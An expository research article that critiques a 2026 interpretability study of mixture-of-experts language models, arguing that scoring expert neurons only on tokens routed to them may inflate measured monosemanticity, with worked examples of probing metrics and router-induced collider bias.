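# Does scoring experts only on the tokens routed to them inflate measured monosemanticity?

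## Routers, experts and the measurement of monosemanticity

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network, usually a language model, whose layers contain many small subnetworks called experts. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a small component called the router picks a few experts to run, so the model can be very large and still use little computation per token. Some interpretability researchers think a neuron in an expert is also more likely to respond to a single recognisable concept than a neuron in a dense network, whose feed-forward layers run in full on every token. But part of the evidence for this comes from an uneven test, in which researchers scored each expert's neurons only on the tokens routed to that expert and scored the dense neurons on all tokens.

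A hypothetical example shows why that might matter. Suppose a mixed text has 10,000 tokens, 500 of them in formulas written in LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use to typeset papers. The router sends 625 tokens to one expert, 400 of them LaTeX. A neuron in that expert fires on 360 of the 400 LaTeX tokens and only 15 of the 225 others, so it looks like a good LaTeX detector. But when the expert is also run on the 9,375 tokens that weren't routed to it, the same neuron fires on 90 of the 100 remaining LaTeX tokens and on 1,485 tokens in file paths, German compounds and lists of chess moves. Across all 10,000 tokens, more than three quarters of its firings are unrelated to LaTeX.

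The main real example of scoring experts only on the tokens routed to them is the probing study in *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026). *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) has since adopted its token filter. How much the choice of tokens, rather than the network, explains the cleaner scores depends on how mixture-of-experts layers work and what the scores measure.

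### Inside the layer

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, carries a vector x for each token through a stack of layers. A dense feed-forward layer turns x into a longer vector h, then projects h back down with a learned matrix, W_down. In most current models, h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), where W_gate and W_up are also learned matrices, Swish is a smooth function that squashes negative numbers towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of h is a neuron. A dense layer computes all of h for every token, so every neuron has an activation on every token.

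An MoE layer replaces this one block with N smaller ones, E_1 to E_N, each with its own matrices and its own h. The modern version goes back to Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, who placed up to thousands of experts between the layers of a recurrent language model. The vector x goes to the router first. In most open models, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the router is a single linear map that gives one score per expert. It keeps the N_A highest scores and drops the rest. In the scheme of Shazeer and colleagues, a softmax then turns the surviving scores into gate weights g_i, positive numbers that add up to one, while every other expert gets g_i = 0. The layer's output is the weighted sum

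y = Σ g_i E_i(x).

With four experts, N_A = 2 and scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, the router keeps experts 1 and 2, the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 E_1(x) + 0.27 E_2(x). Experts 3 and 4 would add nothing to the output, so the software never runs them, which saves computation. As a result, an expert's h does not exist for tokens that aren't routed to it unless someone computes it separately.

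The ratio N_A/N is the routing sparsity, and a smaller ratio means sparser routing. For each token, Mixtral-8x7B, an early open MoE model, runs 2 of 8 experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), Kimi K3 runs 16 of 896, under 2%, plus two shared experts that process every token. Models also differ in how they choose experts. K3 adds a correction bias to each expert's score before choosing, while the first few MoE layers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use a fixed hash of the token's ID.

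A model's performance depends heavily on which experts the router chooses. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports ablations on a model that runs eight experts per token. Discarding the gate weights but keeping the router's choice of experts raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 50%. Choosing eight experts at random raised it by 1,667%. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing disagreement about what the router sorts by. Some researchers find experts that prefer subject domains, while others find that routing mostly follows token identity or syntax. In either case, the tokens routed to an expert are nothing like a random sample of text.

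Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, write the same layer in a form that is easier to compare with dense networks. They lay the h vectors of all the experts end to end and multiply each by its gate weight. The result is algebraically identical to one very wide feed-forward layer in which most neurons are at zero on any given token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 768 neurons per expert, that makes 98,304 neurons per layer, of which at most 6,144 can be active at once. In this form, an expert neuron has a value on every token, called its gated activation, which is zero on unrouted tokens. Its forced activation is the value it gives when someone runs its expert on a token regardless of the router, as in the LaTeX example.

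### Superposition, and two meanings of "monosemantic"

Networks seem to represent far more features of their input than they have neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can work by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because the presence of one feature makes its neighbours look slightly present too, but the interference stays small as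 long as features rarely occur together.

A layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) attributes to the pigeonhole principle. Some neurons must be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to just one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found polysemantic neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models, a family of dense language models. They looked for neurons that detect two-word compounds such as "social security" and found many that distinguished the compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. But on a much wider body of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

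"Monosemantic" is used for two properties, and one can hold without the other. The first is low overlap between feature directions, which doesn't depend on how those directions line up with neurons. The second is alignment, where a feature's direction coincides with the axis of a single neuron. For example, if two features in a layer with two neurons point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), they don't overlap and each has its own neuron. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), their overlap is still zero and a later layer can still read either feature without interference, but both neurons now respond to both features.

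In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) use "more monosemantic" to mean only less superposition. They note that neurons stay polysemantic when features are orthogonal but not aligned with individual neurons. So a toy model that shows reduced overlap and a probing study that finds clean single neurons do not straightforwardly confirm each other, even if both papers use the word "monosemantic". A clean neuron also does not imply low overlap, because a network can give an important concept its own neuron while representing hundreds of rarer ones in superposition in the rest of the layer.

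### Probing with k neurons

The usual test for alignment is k-sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues developed for language models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations, and a k-sparse probe is limited to k neurons.

The researcher collects tokens and labels each one c = 1 if it carries the concept (say, it sits inside a LaTeX formula) and c = 0 if it doesn't. Every neuron j then gets a rank according to how far its average activation differs between the two classes:

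a_j = |mean of h_j where c = 1 − mean of h_j where c = 0|.

A logistic regression takes the k neurons with the largest gaps and converts a weighted sum of their activations into a probability that the concept is present. This probe is scored on tokens held out of the fitting. If it does about as well at k = 1 as at k = 64, the usual interpretation is that the network has a neuron dedicated to the concept. If it does badly at k = 1 but improves as k grows, the concept is usually taken to be spread over many polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the second pattern can also occur without polysemantic neurons. A network might have no neuron for athletes but a monosemantic neuron for each sport, and a probe for athletes would then need several of them.

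The scores themselves are easiest to see on the invented LaTeX neuron and its 625 routed tokens, counting each firing as a prediction of LaTeX:

- Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 360 of 375, or 0.96.
- Recall is the share of LaTeX tokens that the neuron catches: 360 of 400, or 0.90.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.96 × 0.90 / (0.96 + 0.90) = 0.93. It is low whenever either of them is low.
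- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no firing threshold. It is the chance that a random LaTeX token produces a higher activation than a random non-LaTeX token, with ties counting half. For a neuron that is simply on or off, with a false-alarm rate of 15 in 225, it comes to (1 + 0.90 − 0.07)/2 = 0.92.

All four numbers depend on the sample as well as the neuron. Choosing negatives is difficult even without a router. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, very few will refer to people of any kind, so the probe can't distinguish a politician neuron from a person neuron. In practice, they found a neuron that scored an F1 above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, even though titles made up less than half of its activations by raw count. The rest were section headings, which were too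 rare among the random negatives to lower the score much.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a stricter standard, testing whether a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to a concept. Taken literally, "only" means that an expert neuron must also be tested on tokens that the router would have sent to other experts.

### Letting a model write the label

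Probing can only find concepts that the researcher thought of beforehand. Automated interpretation avoids this limit by using one language model to write a label for a neuron and then a model to test the label. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used this method on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 was given passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and true values. Just over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8. OpenAI conceded that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the passages used to write them, since they only describe a correlation.

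In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced a simpler test called detection. The scoring model receives the label and a set of passages, and must identify which passages activate the feature. Some of them do not, so the score falls if the label is too broad and causes false alarms, or too narrow and causes misses. They also note that the earlier practice of oversampling the most strongly activating passages introduces bias.

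Herbst and colleagues apply a version of this method to whole experts. The sampling problem from probing also arises here, in two places. An explainer given only routed passages has no evidence of how a neuron would respond to other passages, and the source of the non-activating passages determines which mistakes the scorer can make.

### The question in symbols

Write R_e = 1 when the router sends a token to expert e, and let M be any of the scores above. The routed-token score is M computed under P(h, c | R_e = 1), the joint distribution of activation and concept among the expert's routed tokens. The all-token score is M under P(h, c). If π is the share of tokens that reach the expert, the two distributions are related by

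P(h, c) = π P(h, c | R_e = 1) + (1 − π) P(h, c | R_e = 0).

In a dense layer, π is 1 and the two scores are equal. In an MoE layer with evenly loaded experts, π is N_A/N, the fraction of experts active per token, so a routed-token score leaves out about 94% of tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 98% in Kimi K3.

The all-token score also requires deciding what h is on tokens not routed to the expert. With gated activations, the LaTeX neuron has 360 hits, 15 false alarms and 140 misses over all 10,000 tokens, for an F1 of 0.82. With forced activations, it has 450 hits, 1,500 false alarms and 50 misses, for an F1 of 0.37. The routed-token F1 was 0.93. These three scores estimate different quantities, and it is not obvious which one somebody means when they call a neuron monosemantic.

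Whichever convention one picks for M_all, the gap between the two architectures splits into two parts:

M_routed(MoE) − M_all(dense) = [M_routed(MoE) − M_all(MoE)] + [M_all(MoE) − M_all(dense)].

Published comparisons report M_routed(MoE) − M_all(dense), which scores experts only on the tokens routed to them but the dense network on all tokens. The claim that sparse routing makes neurons monosemantic concerns M_all(MoE) − M_all(dense), which scores both networks on all tokens. The difference between these two quantities, M_routed(MoE) − M_all(MoE), is the inflation, and no published study appears to have measured it directly.

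Scoring an expert only on its routed tokens can also lower measured monosemanticity. If the router sends an expert only mathematical prose, some with LaTeX and some without, the negatives are harder than average, and the routed-token score may understate how well the neuron does on ordinary text. The router and the neuron also compute their outputs from the same input x, so selecting tokens by the router's decision can create or hide an association between activation and concept, which is known as collider bias.

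## The 2026 study that scored expert neurons on routed tokens only

Earlier work on toy models had suggested that sparser routing reduces superposition. Herbst and colleagues tested this idea on full-size language models and presented the results at ICML 2026. They concluded that expert neurons are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers, and that the gap widens as routing gets sparser.

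### Twelve models and 58 concepts

The study covers six MoE models and six dense ones, matched by active parameters, the number a model uses on any one token. The four main pairs are OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-1B, Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B, GLM-4.7-Flash with Llama-3.2-3B, and Mixtral-8x7B with Pythia-12B. Only the first two pairs come from the same model family. The Mixtral pair is probably the loosest match. Pythia's feed-forward layers use an older activation function (GELU) and lack the multiplicative gate found in the other models, so its neuron activations are a slightly different kind of quantity. The authors also ran Mixtral at 8-bit precision and the other models at 16-bit.

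The 58 concepts consist of 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts, 20 code concepts and 10 simple properties of text. Herbst and colleagues took the parts of speech from a tagged version of Wikipedia and found the rest with regular expressions (search patterns) in the Pile, a large public collection of text. Many of the concepts are quite superficial, such as whether a token contains a digit, sits in the denominator of a fraction or belongs to an import statement in a program. Some also overlap, so they are not 58 independent tests. For example, mathematics, inline mathematics and display mathematics count as three concepts.

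For each concept, the authors collected 5,000 tokens, balanced between tokens that carry the concept and tokens that don't.

### The token filter

Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens routed to each expert, to measure the representation "as it exists strictly within the expert's local subspace". They acknowledge that "the router has already acted as an initial coarse filter". This choice makes sense for studying what an expert's neurons do while the expert is running, but the dense layers kept all 5,000 tokens.

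They then trained each probe on 75% of the remaining tokens and tested it on the other 25%, using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons. They did this for every layer of every model, and for every expert in each MoE layer. The reported score for a concept is the F1 of the best layer, which in an MoE model is the layer containing the best expert. They describe this as comparing the "upper bound of interpretability" in the two architectures. The reported score is the highest from 36 layers in Qwen3-4B but from 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which favours the MoE model even if its neurons are no more monosemantic.

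The filter also leaves much less data. The paper gives no token counts after filtering, so the last two columns of this table are illustrative, calculated as if the router spread the 5,000 tokens evenly over the experts.

| Model | Routed experts | Active per token | Neurons per expert | Tokens left | Test tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 14,336 | 1,250 | 313 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 625 | 156 |
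| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 2,880 | 625 | 156 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 64, plus 2 shared | 6 | 1,536 | 469 | 117 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64, plus 1 shared | 4 | 1,536 | 313 | 78 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 768 | 313 | 78 |
| Any dense model | none | none | 8,192 to 20,480 per layer | 5,000 | 1,250 |

Real routing is uneven, so some experts will receive far more tokens than average and others only a handful. Even an expert that receives the average number has only 78 test tokens, half of them positive, so missing one positive lowers an otherwise perfect probe's F1 from 1.00 to 0.987. The same miss in a dense model's test set lowers F1 by less than 0.001. Averaging over 58 concepts removes much of this noise, but not the upward bias from picking the best of many noisy scores.

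### The MoE models' lead

Herbst and colleagues found that the MoE model scored higher than the dense model in every pair, with the widest gap at k = 1. The experts often needed only one neuron to score almost perfectly, while the dense models needed more to reach similar scores. The researchers take this as evidence that expert neurons are closer to monosemantic.

The paper shows these scores only as charts, so the values here are estimates read from the axes. In the main comparison, the average F1 scores lie between roughly 0.80 and 1.00, so the gap at k = 1 is at most about 0.2. Scores for individual concepts go down to about 0.6. For the dense models, a probe that labels every token positive in a balanced sample gets an F1 of 0.67. Against that baseline, a dense score near 0.6 or 0.7 is close to useless, while an average above 0.80 is well above it. The baseline for an expert could be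 higher or lower, depending on what share of its routed tokens carry the concept.

The MoE models lead in all four concept categories, and almost every concept scores higher in the MoE model than in its dense partner. Their scores also vary less across concepts. The shaded bands around the averages are 95% confidence intervals over concepts, so they do not show the uncertainty in any single score, which is where small test sets would matter.

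MoE models might score higher simply because they have more parameters in total. To test this, the authors compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its 7 billion. OLMoE still scored clearly higher, so total size is unlikely to explain the gap. But the authors again filtered only OLMoE's tokens, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sparse routing from the effect of the filter.

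### Sparser routing, higher scores

Herbst and colleagues also compared the MoE models with one another. The models with the sparsest routing scored highest, and Mixtral, which has the densest, scored lowest. The differences are small, since the averages in this chart all lie between about 0.90 and 1.00. The researchers nonetheless feature the trend prominently in their summary for the general public, where they write that "the fewer modules used at once, the cleaner this effect becomes".

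The filter removes more tokens in models with sparser routing, which weakens what could have been the study's best evidence, a comparison among only MoE models that were all filtered. An average Mixtral expert keeps a quarter of the tokens, while an average Qwen3 expert keeps a sixteenth. If filtering raises the scores, and raises them more when it removes more tokens, it would produce the same trend even if the neurons in all the models were equally polysemantic.

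The chart also shows only four routing ratios: 0.06, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.25. These match the six models if shared experts count as active, with Qwen3, GLM and Mixtral each alone at one ratio and the other three models together at 0.12. Mixtral is the only model at the dense end. Its experts are also five to nineteen times as wide as the other models', it has only 256 of them in total, and it is the only model the authors compressed to 8 bits.

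### How the causal claim changed

Herbst and colleagues have softened their explanation of these results. In the first version, from April 2026, they called reduced polysemanticity a "direct result" of architectural sparsity. By May, they had changed this to "better explained by architectural sparsity than by total parameter count alone", though in the conclusion they still described the property as "directly driven by the architectural constraint of sparse routing". In the conference version, they replaced "directly driven by" with "closely associated with".

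The newer wording is more accurate, since the study compares finished models and never varies the routing alone. But the revision is incomplete, because Herbst and colleagues still call sparse routing "the primary driver of reduced polysemanticity in our comparisons" in the conference version. They also say the result is "better explained by sparsity than by parameter count", but they don't compare either explanation with a third, the token filter.

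### Labelling whole experts

If individual neurons are monosemantic and the router sends each expert related tokens, then one sentence might be enough to describe what a whole expert does. Herbst and colleagues tested this on about a thousand experts, which were all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE and three of Qwen3.

To find passages where an expert contributed the most, the researchers first multiplied its gate weight by the magnitude of its output vector. This product is the size of the expert's contribution to the model's running state. The gate weight alone isn't enough, because an expert with a high weight can still output almost nothing. The researchers then ranked 32-token snippets from a pool of 2 million tokens by the largest such contribution in each, and kept the top 40 for each expert.

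Gemini 3 Flash Preview read 20 of these snippets, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second copy of the model then tried to use the label to tell 10 of the expert's top snippets from 10 snippets on which other experts in the layer were highly active. Most labels scored an F1 above 0.8, and Qwen3's often exceeded 0.9.

Unlike the probing study after filtering, this test has a fixed balance of positives and negatives. The negatives also come from tokens that the router sent to other experts, so the label has to distinguish one expert's work from that of the others. But all the snippets come from the very top of each expert's range. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, and its label is based on 20 short snippets, so a good score does not show that the label describes what the expert usually does.

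Some labels are too narrow. One OLMoE expert was labelled "Predicts achievement and overcoming verbs following modal verbs, adverbs, and infinitives" because a few striking snippets contained words like "defeat" and "prevail", but the expert also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". The scorer made no false alarms but found only one of the ten positives, for an F1 of 0.18. Other labels are so general that it is hard to tell the experts apart. In an early layer of ERNIE, one expert's label is "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms", and several of its neighbours have labels that mean almost the same thing.

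The authors also did not run the procedure on a dense model. They write that experts, "unlike dense FFNs, behave as causally coherent units" (an FFN is a feed-forward network), but they give evidence only about experts. A dense layer may well be harder to label, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### The trigger-target test

A label can describe the passages an expert responds to most strongly even if the expert has little influence on the model's output. To test for influence, Herbst and colleagues picked 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 short texts for each expert from its label alone. Every text has a trigger word that the expert should run on and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In one example about "the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

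The authors then ranked all the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, an estimate of how much each expert's output directly raises the model's score for the target word. In most of the matched texts, the expert ranked first or at least among the top eight. As a control, they tested the same experts on texts written for other experts, and in 80% of cases the router did not select the expert.

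Both figures are less impressive than they look. OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token, so being in the top eight mostly means that the router selected the expert. Since there are 64 experts, one chosen at random would not be selected for 87.5% of tokens. On the control texts, the experts went unselected slightly less often than that, which does not fit well with the authors' description of them as "almost never routed". When a trigger word spans several tokens, the authors use the one with the highest gate weight for the expert, which could account for the difference. The evidence comes from the contrast between matched and control texts, and from the share of matched texts where the expert ranked first.

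That contrast supports the labels. The texts are new, and the router could have sent the trigger words to other experts, so the authors did not guarantee the result by choosing the tokens in advance. But the contrast is evidence about whole experts, and an expert can have a clear overall function while its individual neurons are polysemantic. The test is also weaker than the authors' phrase "true causal mechanics" suggests, because attribution estimates an expert's direct contribution without removing the expert to see what changes. In their impact statement, the authors recommend checking labels with ablations, which do remove the expert.

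### A correction made elsewhere in the paper

The authors also measured how specialised each expert is. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared the mix of clusters each expert receives with the average mix for its layer. The score is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no clusters.

In this part of the paper, Herbst and colleagues address the problems that the token filter raises. They note that common words dominate any sample of text, so an expert's tokens are informative only relative to the layer's base rate, and that experts process very different numbers of tokens, so a small sample can make an expert look specialised by chance. They therefore use a baseline, which the probing study lacks. For each expert, they simulate a random one that draws the same number of tokens from the layer's average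 mix, and subtract its score from the real expert's.

With 5,000 clusters, the OLMoE expert that closes LaTeX brackets has a specialisation score of only 0.065 for the tokens it receives, against 0.349 for the tokens it promotes. Another expert, which handles fragments of Asian and African names, scores 0.176 for the tokens it receives, one of the highest values in the model. These scores might seem to suggest that the filter hardly matters, because if experts receive something close to the layer's usual mix of tokens, filtering should not change the sample much.

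But these scores are based on token identity and ignore context, so a comma in a formula and a comma in a novel fall into the same cluster. In the authors' case study, the bracket-closing expert is active mainly in dense mathematical notation, which is the context a probe for LaTeX concepts depends on. The share of positives can therefore change a lot even when the specialisation score is low.

### Missing information

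Several details that would help to estimate the inflation are absent from the paper. Herbst and colleagues do not report:

- how many tokens remained for each expert and concept after filtering, or what share of them carried the concept;
- whether they set a minimum sample size, and what they did with experts that received only positives or only negatives;
- whether they chose the best expert on the training tokens, on the test tokens or on separate data (they describe only the 75/25 split);
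- whether they chose the best layer and expert afresh for each k, in which case the k = 1 and k = 64 scores may come from different parts of the model;
- whether they probed the shared experts in ERNIE and GLM, which run on every token and so lose nothing to the filter;
- how the winning experts score on all 5,000 tokens, with either gated or forced activations;
- how the dense models score on a similarly filtered sample.

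The last two matter most, because either would show directly how much the scores depend on the choice of tokens. The others mainly affect how much one can trust the existing scores. An appendix chart shows, for each concept, how many experts come within 95% of the best expert's F1, which gives some idea of whether the best experts are isolated cases, although all the experts it counts went through the same filter.

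The authors do not list the routed-token filter among their limitations. They do say that they had to leave out the largest MoE models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and that some superposition probably remains within experts and possibly between them. Their probes would have difficulty detecting superposition between experts, because the filter excludes tokens routed elsewhere. If the router sends half of all LaTeX tokens to other experts, for example, those tokens do not count as misses.

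Some of the gaps should be fairly easy to fill. Herbst and colleagues say in the notes to their public code that the repository includes the probing results for all 12 models and scripts to reproduce every experiment. Most of the experiments run on two consumer graphics cards with the smaller MoE models.

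## Collider bias and Berkson's paradox in a router

The token filter can affect Herbst and colleagues' scores in some ways that follow from probability alone. Selecting tokens by the router's decision can make two unrelated features look related, and a probe can then use a neuron for one feature to predict the other. Medical statisticians have known about this effect since the 1940s.

### Berkson's hospital

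Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, pointed out that hospital records can show a relationship between two unrelated diseases. At the time, some doctors removed gall bladders to treat diabetes because they believed that diabetes and gall bladder inflammation were related.

Downey (2022), in *Jumping to Conclusions*, works through a simplified version of the argument. In a population of one million, 1% of people have diabetes and 3% have an inflamed gall bladder, independently of each other. The chance of appearing in the hospital sample is 1% for a person with neither disease, 5% for a person with one, and 9.75% for a person with both. The sample contains 514 people with diabetes, of whom 29 (5.7%) also have gall bladder disease, and 11,088 people without diabetes, of whom 1,485 (13.4%) have gall bladder disease. In the whole population,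 the rate is 3% in both groups. A doctor who saw only the hospital patients might conclude that diabetes protects against gall bladder disease.

This is because people are usually in hospital for some illness. A patient without diabetes was probably admitted for something else, possibly gall bladder disease.

Epidemiologists now explain Berkson's paradox with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A variable with arrows from two others is a collider, and selecting on it can make its causes look related. *Covariates*, an online teaching text, summarises a Hollywood example from Elwert and Winship (2014). Suppose talent and beauty are unrelated, but either can make an actor successful. Then a successful actor who lacks one must have the other.

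Hernán and colleagues argued in *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) that many apparently different biases in medical studies come from conditioning on a common effect of two variables. One variable is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. Confounding, by contrast, comes from a common cause.

### The router as a collider

Let A and B be two features of text, such as LaTeX and German compounds. Each changes the vector x that enters the layer, x determines the router's scores, and the scores determine whether the expert runs. In a causal diagram, arrows therefore lead from both A and B to R_e, which equals 1 when the router sends the token to the expert. One of the expert's neurons responds to B, so another arrow leads from B to that neuron.

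The router chooses its experts before that neuron computes anything, so the neuron has no effect on the router. The definition in *A structural approach to selection bias* still applies because it includes causes of the exposure. Here the neuron's activation is the exposure, B is its cause, and A is the concept the researcher is probing for. Keeping only the tokens with R_e = 1 conditions on a common effect of A and B, so the B neuron can become informative about A.

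Earlier language-model research applied collider bias to the selection of training text rather than to routing. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, used it to explain how this selection can teach a model false associations, for example between gender and dates.

### Two features and one expert

Suppose features A and B are independent, each occurs in 10% of tokens, and the router sends a token to the expert if it contains at least one of them. A linear router can do this by giving each feature a weight of 1 and accepting any score above 0.5. These numbers, like those in the other worked router examples below, are illustrative.

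| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 100 | 900 | 900 | 8,100 | 10,000 |
| Routed tokens | 100 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 1,900 |

Over all tokens, the correlation between A and B is 0. Among the routed tokens, A and B each occur with probability 0.526 and occur together with probability 0.053. Their covariance is 0.053 − 0.526² = −0.224, and dividing by the variance, 0.526 × 0.474 = 0.249, gives a correlation of −0.9. For two features that each occur with frequency p over all tokens, the correlation among routed tokens is always −(1 − p), so it gets closer to −1 as the features get rarer.

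Suppose a neuron fires on every B token and on nothing else, and we probe it for A. A neuron that goes silent on A counts as much as one that fires on A, because k-sparse probing ignores the sign of the gap when it ranks neurons and logistic regression can give a neuron a negative weight. The B neuron is silent on 900 of the routed tokens, and A is present on all 900. As a detector of A, its silence has a precision of 1, a recall of 900/1,000 = 0.9 and an F1 of 0.947.

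Over all tokens, the same neuron is silent 9,000 times, and A is present in 900 of those cases. That is 10%, the same as A's frequency in the text, so the silence carries no information about A. The F1 drops to 0.18.

The neuron in this example is monosemantic for B, but it would be wrong to conclude that A has a dedicated neuron too, because the expert may have none. An average over many concepts would then count both A and B as cleanly represented, instead of only B. If the expert has a good neuron for A, the probe will normally pick that neuron and the collider makes no difference. The bias therefore inflates scores most for concepts that the expert represents badly.

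The collider accounts for only part of the 0.947, because the filter also changes the base rate. Calling every routed token an A token would score 0.69. In a sample balanced between A and not-A, like those of Herbst and colleagues, the filter would remove 90% of the negatives. Calling every remaining token positive would then score 0.952, slightly more than the silent B neuron, which would still score 0.947. AUC would distinguish the two, at 0.95 for the silent neuron and 0.5 for the trivial rule, but F1 alone would not show whether the probe had learned anything from the neuron.

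Real routers are unlikely to be this strict. Let r_11 be the probability that the expert runs on a token with both features, r_10 and r_01 the probabilities for tokens with only A or only B, and r_00 the probability for tokens with neither. Selection then multiplies the odds ratio between A and B, which is 1 for unrelated features, by

r_11 r_00 / (r_10 r_01).

For the hospital sample, this factor is 0.0975 × 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.39. In the strict router example it is 0, because the expert never runs on a token with neither feature. A leakier router might run the expert on 75% of tokens with both features, 50% of tokens with one and 5% of tokens with neither. The factor is then 0.15, and the correlation among routed tokens is −0.38. Predicting A whenever the B neuron is silent gives an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for predicting A on every routed token.

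The factor can also be 1 or more. If each feature multiplies the chance of selection by a fixed amount, whether or not the other is present, A and B stay independent among the routed tokens. If the expert rarely runs unless both features are present, A and B can become positively correlated. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* examines this dependence on how the two causes combine, and covers analyses restricted to one value of a binary collider. A routed-token score is one such analysis.

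### A threshold on a weighted score

Features can also vary in strength instead of being simply present or absent. Suppose they follow a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the expert runs when a weighted sum of them, w'x, is above a fixed threshold. (Here x lists the strengths of the features.)

Each feature then splits into a part proportional to the score and a remainder that is independent of the score. Selection leaves the remainders alone and only narrows the spread of the score. If t is the threshold in standard deviations above the mean score, and π is the share of tokens that pass it, the average standardised score of the routed tokens is λ = φ(t)/π, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The score loses a fraction δ = λ(λ − t) of its variance. Since the covariances between the features and the score are given by Σw, the covariance matrix among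 routed tokens is

Σ − δ Σww'Σ / (w'Σw).

For two independent features with unit variance and equal weights, every entry of the matrix that δ multiplies is 1/2. If 6.25% of tokens pass the threshold, t is 1.53, λ is 1.97 and δ is 0.85. Each feature's variance falls from 1 to 0.57 and their covariance falls from 0 to −0.43, so their correlation is −0.74.

| Share of tokens routed | δ | Correlation with two features | Correlation with ten features |
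|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.08 |
| 12.5% | 0.82 | −0.69 | −0.09 |
| 6.25% | 0.85 | −0.74 | −0.09 |

These shares match an average expert in Mixtral, OLMoE and Qwen3 respectively. With two features, the spurious correlation grows as routing gets sparser, which matches the direction of the trend Herbst and colleagues report. With ten equally weighted features, the correlation is small and hardly changes. Whether collider bias could contribute much to the reported trend therefore depends on how many features drive each expert's selection.

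If the router's weights for A and B have opposite signs, so that A raises the expert's score and B lowers it, selection makes A and B positively correlated, because a token with a lot of B is routed to the expert only if it also has a lot of A. A neuron for B would then seem to fire on A.

If two features are already positively correlated, selection can hide the relationship. In Downey's example, the math and verbal SAT scores of about 1,400 young Americans had a correlation of 0.73. Among the 95 whose two scores added up to at least 1,320, the correlation was −0.34. Those 95 are 6.8% of the sample, which is about the share of tokens that an average Qwen3 expert receives. For that share, the Gaussian formula predicts a correlation of about zero, so it correctly predicts a drop but underestimates its size. SAT scores stop at 800, which may explain some of the difference. Features that are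 absent from most tokens are even further from Gaussian, so the formula is best treated as a rough guide to the direction of the change.

### Competition between experts

A router that keeps the top few experts has no fixed threshold. If the router keeps eight, an expert runs when its score is higher than the eighth-highest score among the other experts. This threshold varies from token to token, depending on how much the token's features raise the other experts' scores. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls the difference between an expert's score and this threshold the routing margin.

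A feature can influence which tokens are routed to an expert even if it has no weight in that expert's own score. Suppose feature A raises the expert's score and feature C raises only the scores of rival experts. A token with C then needs more of A to reach the expert, so A and C become positively correlated among the expert's routed tokens. A feature that raises every expert's score by the same amount has no influence because the ranking stays the same.

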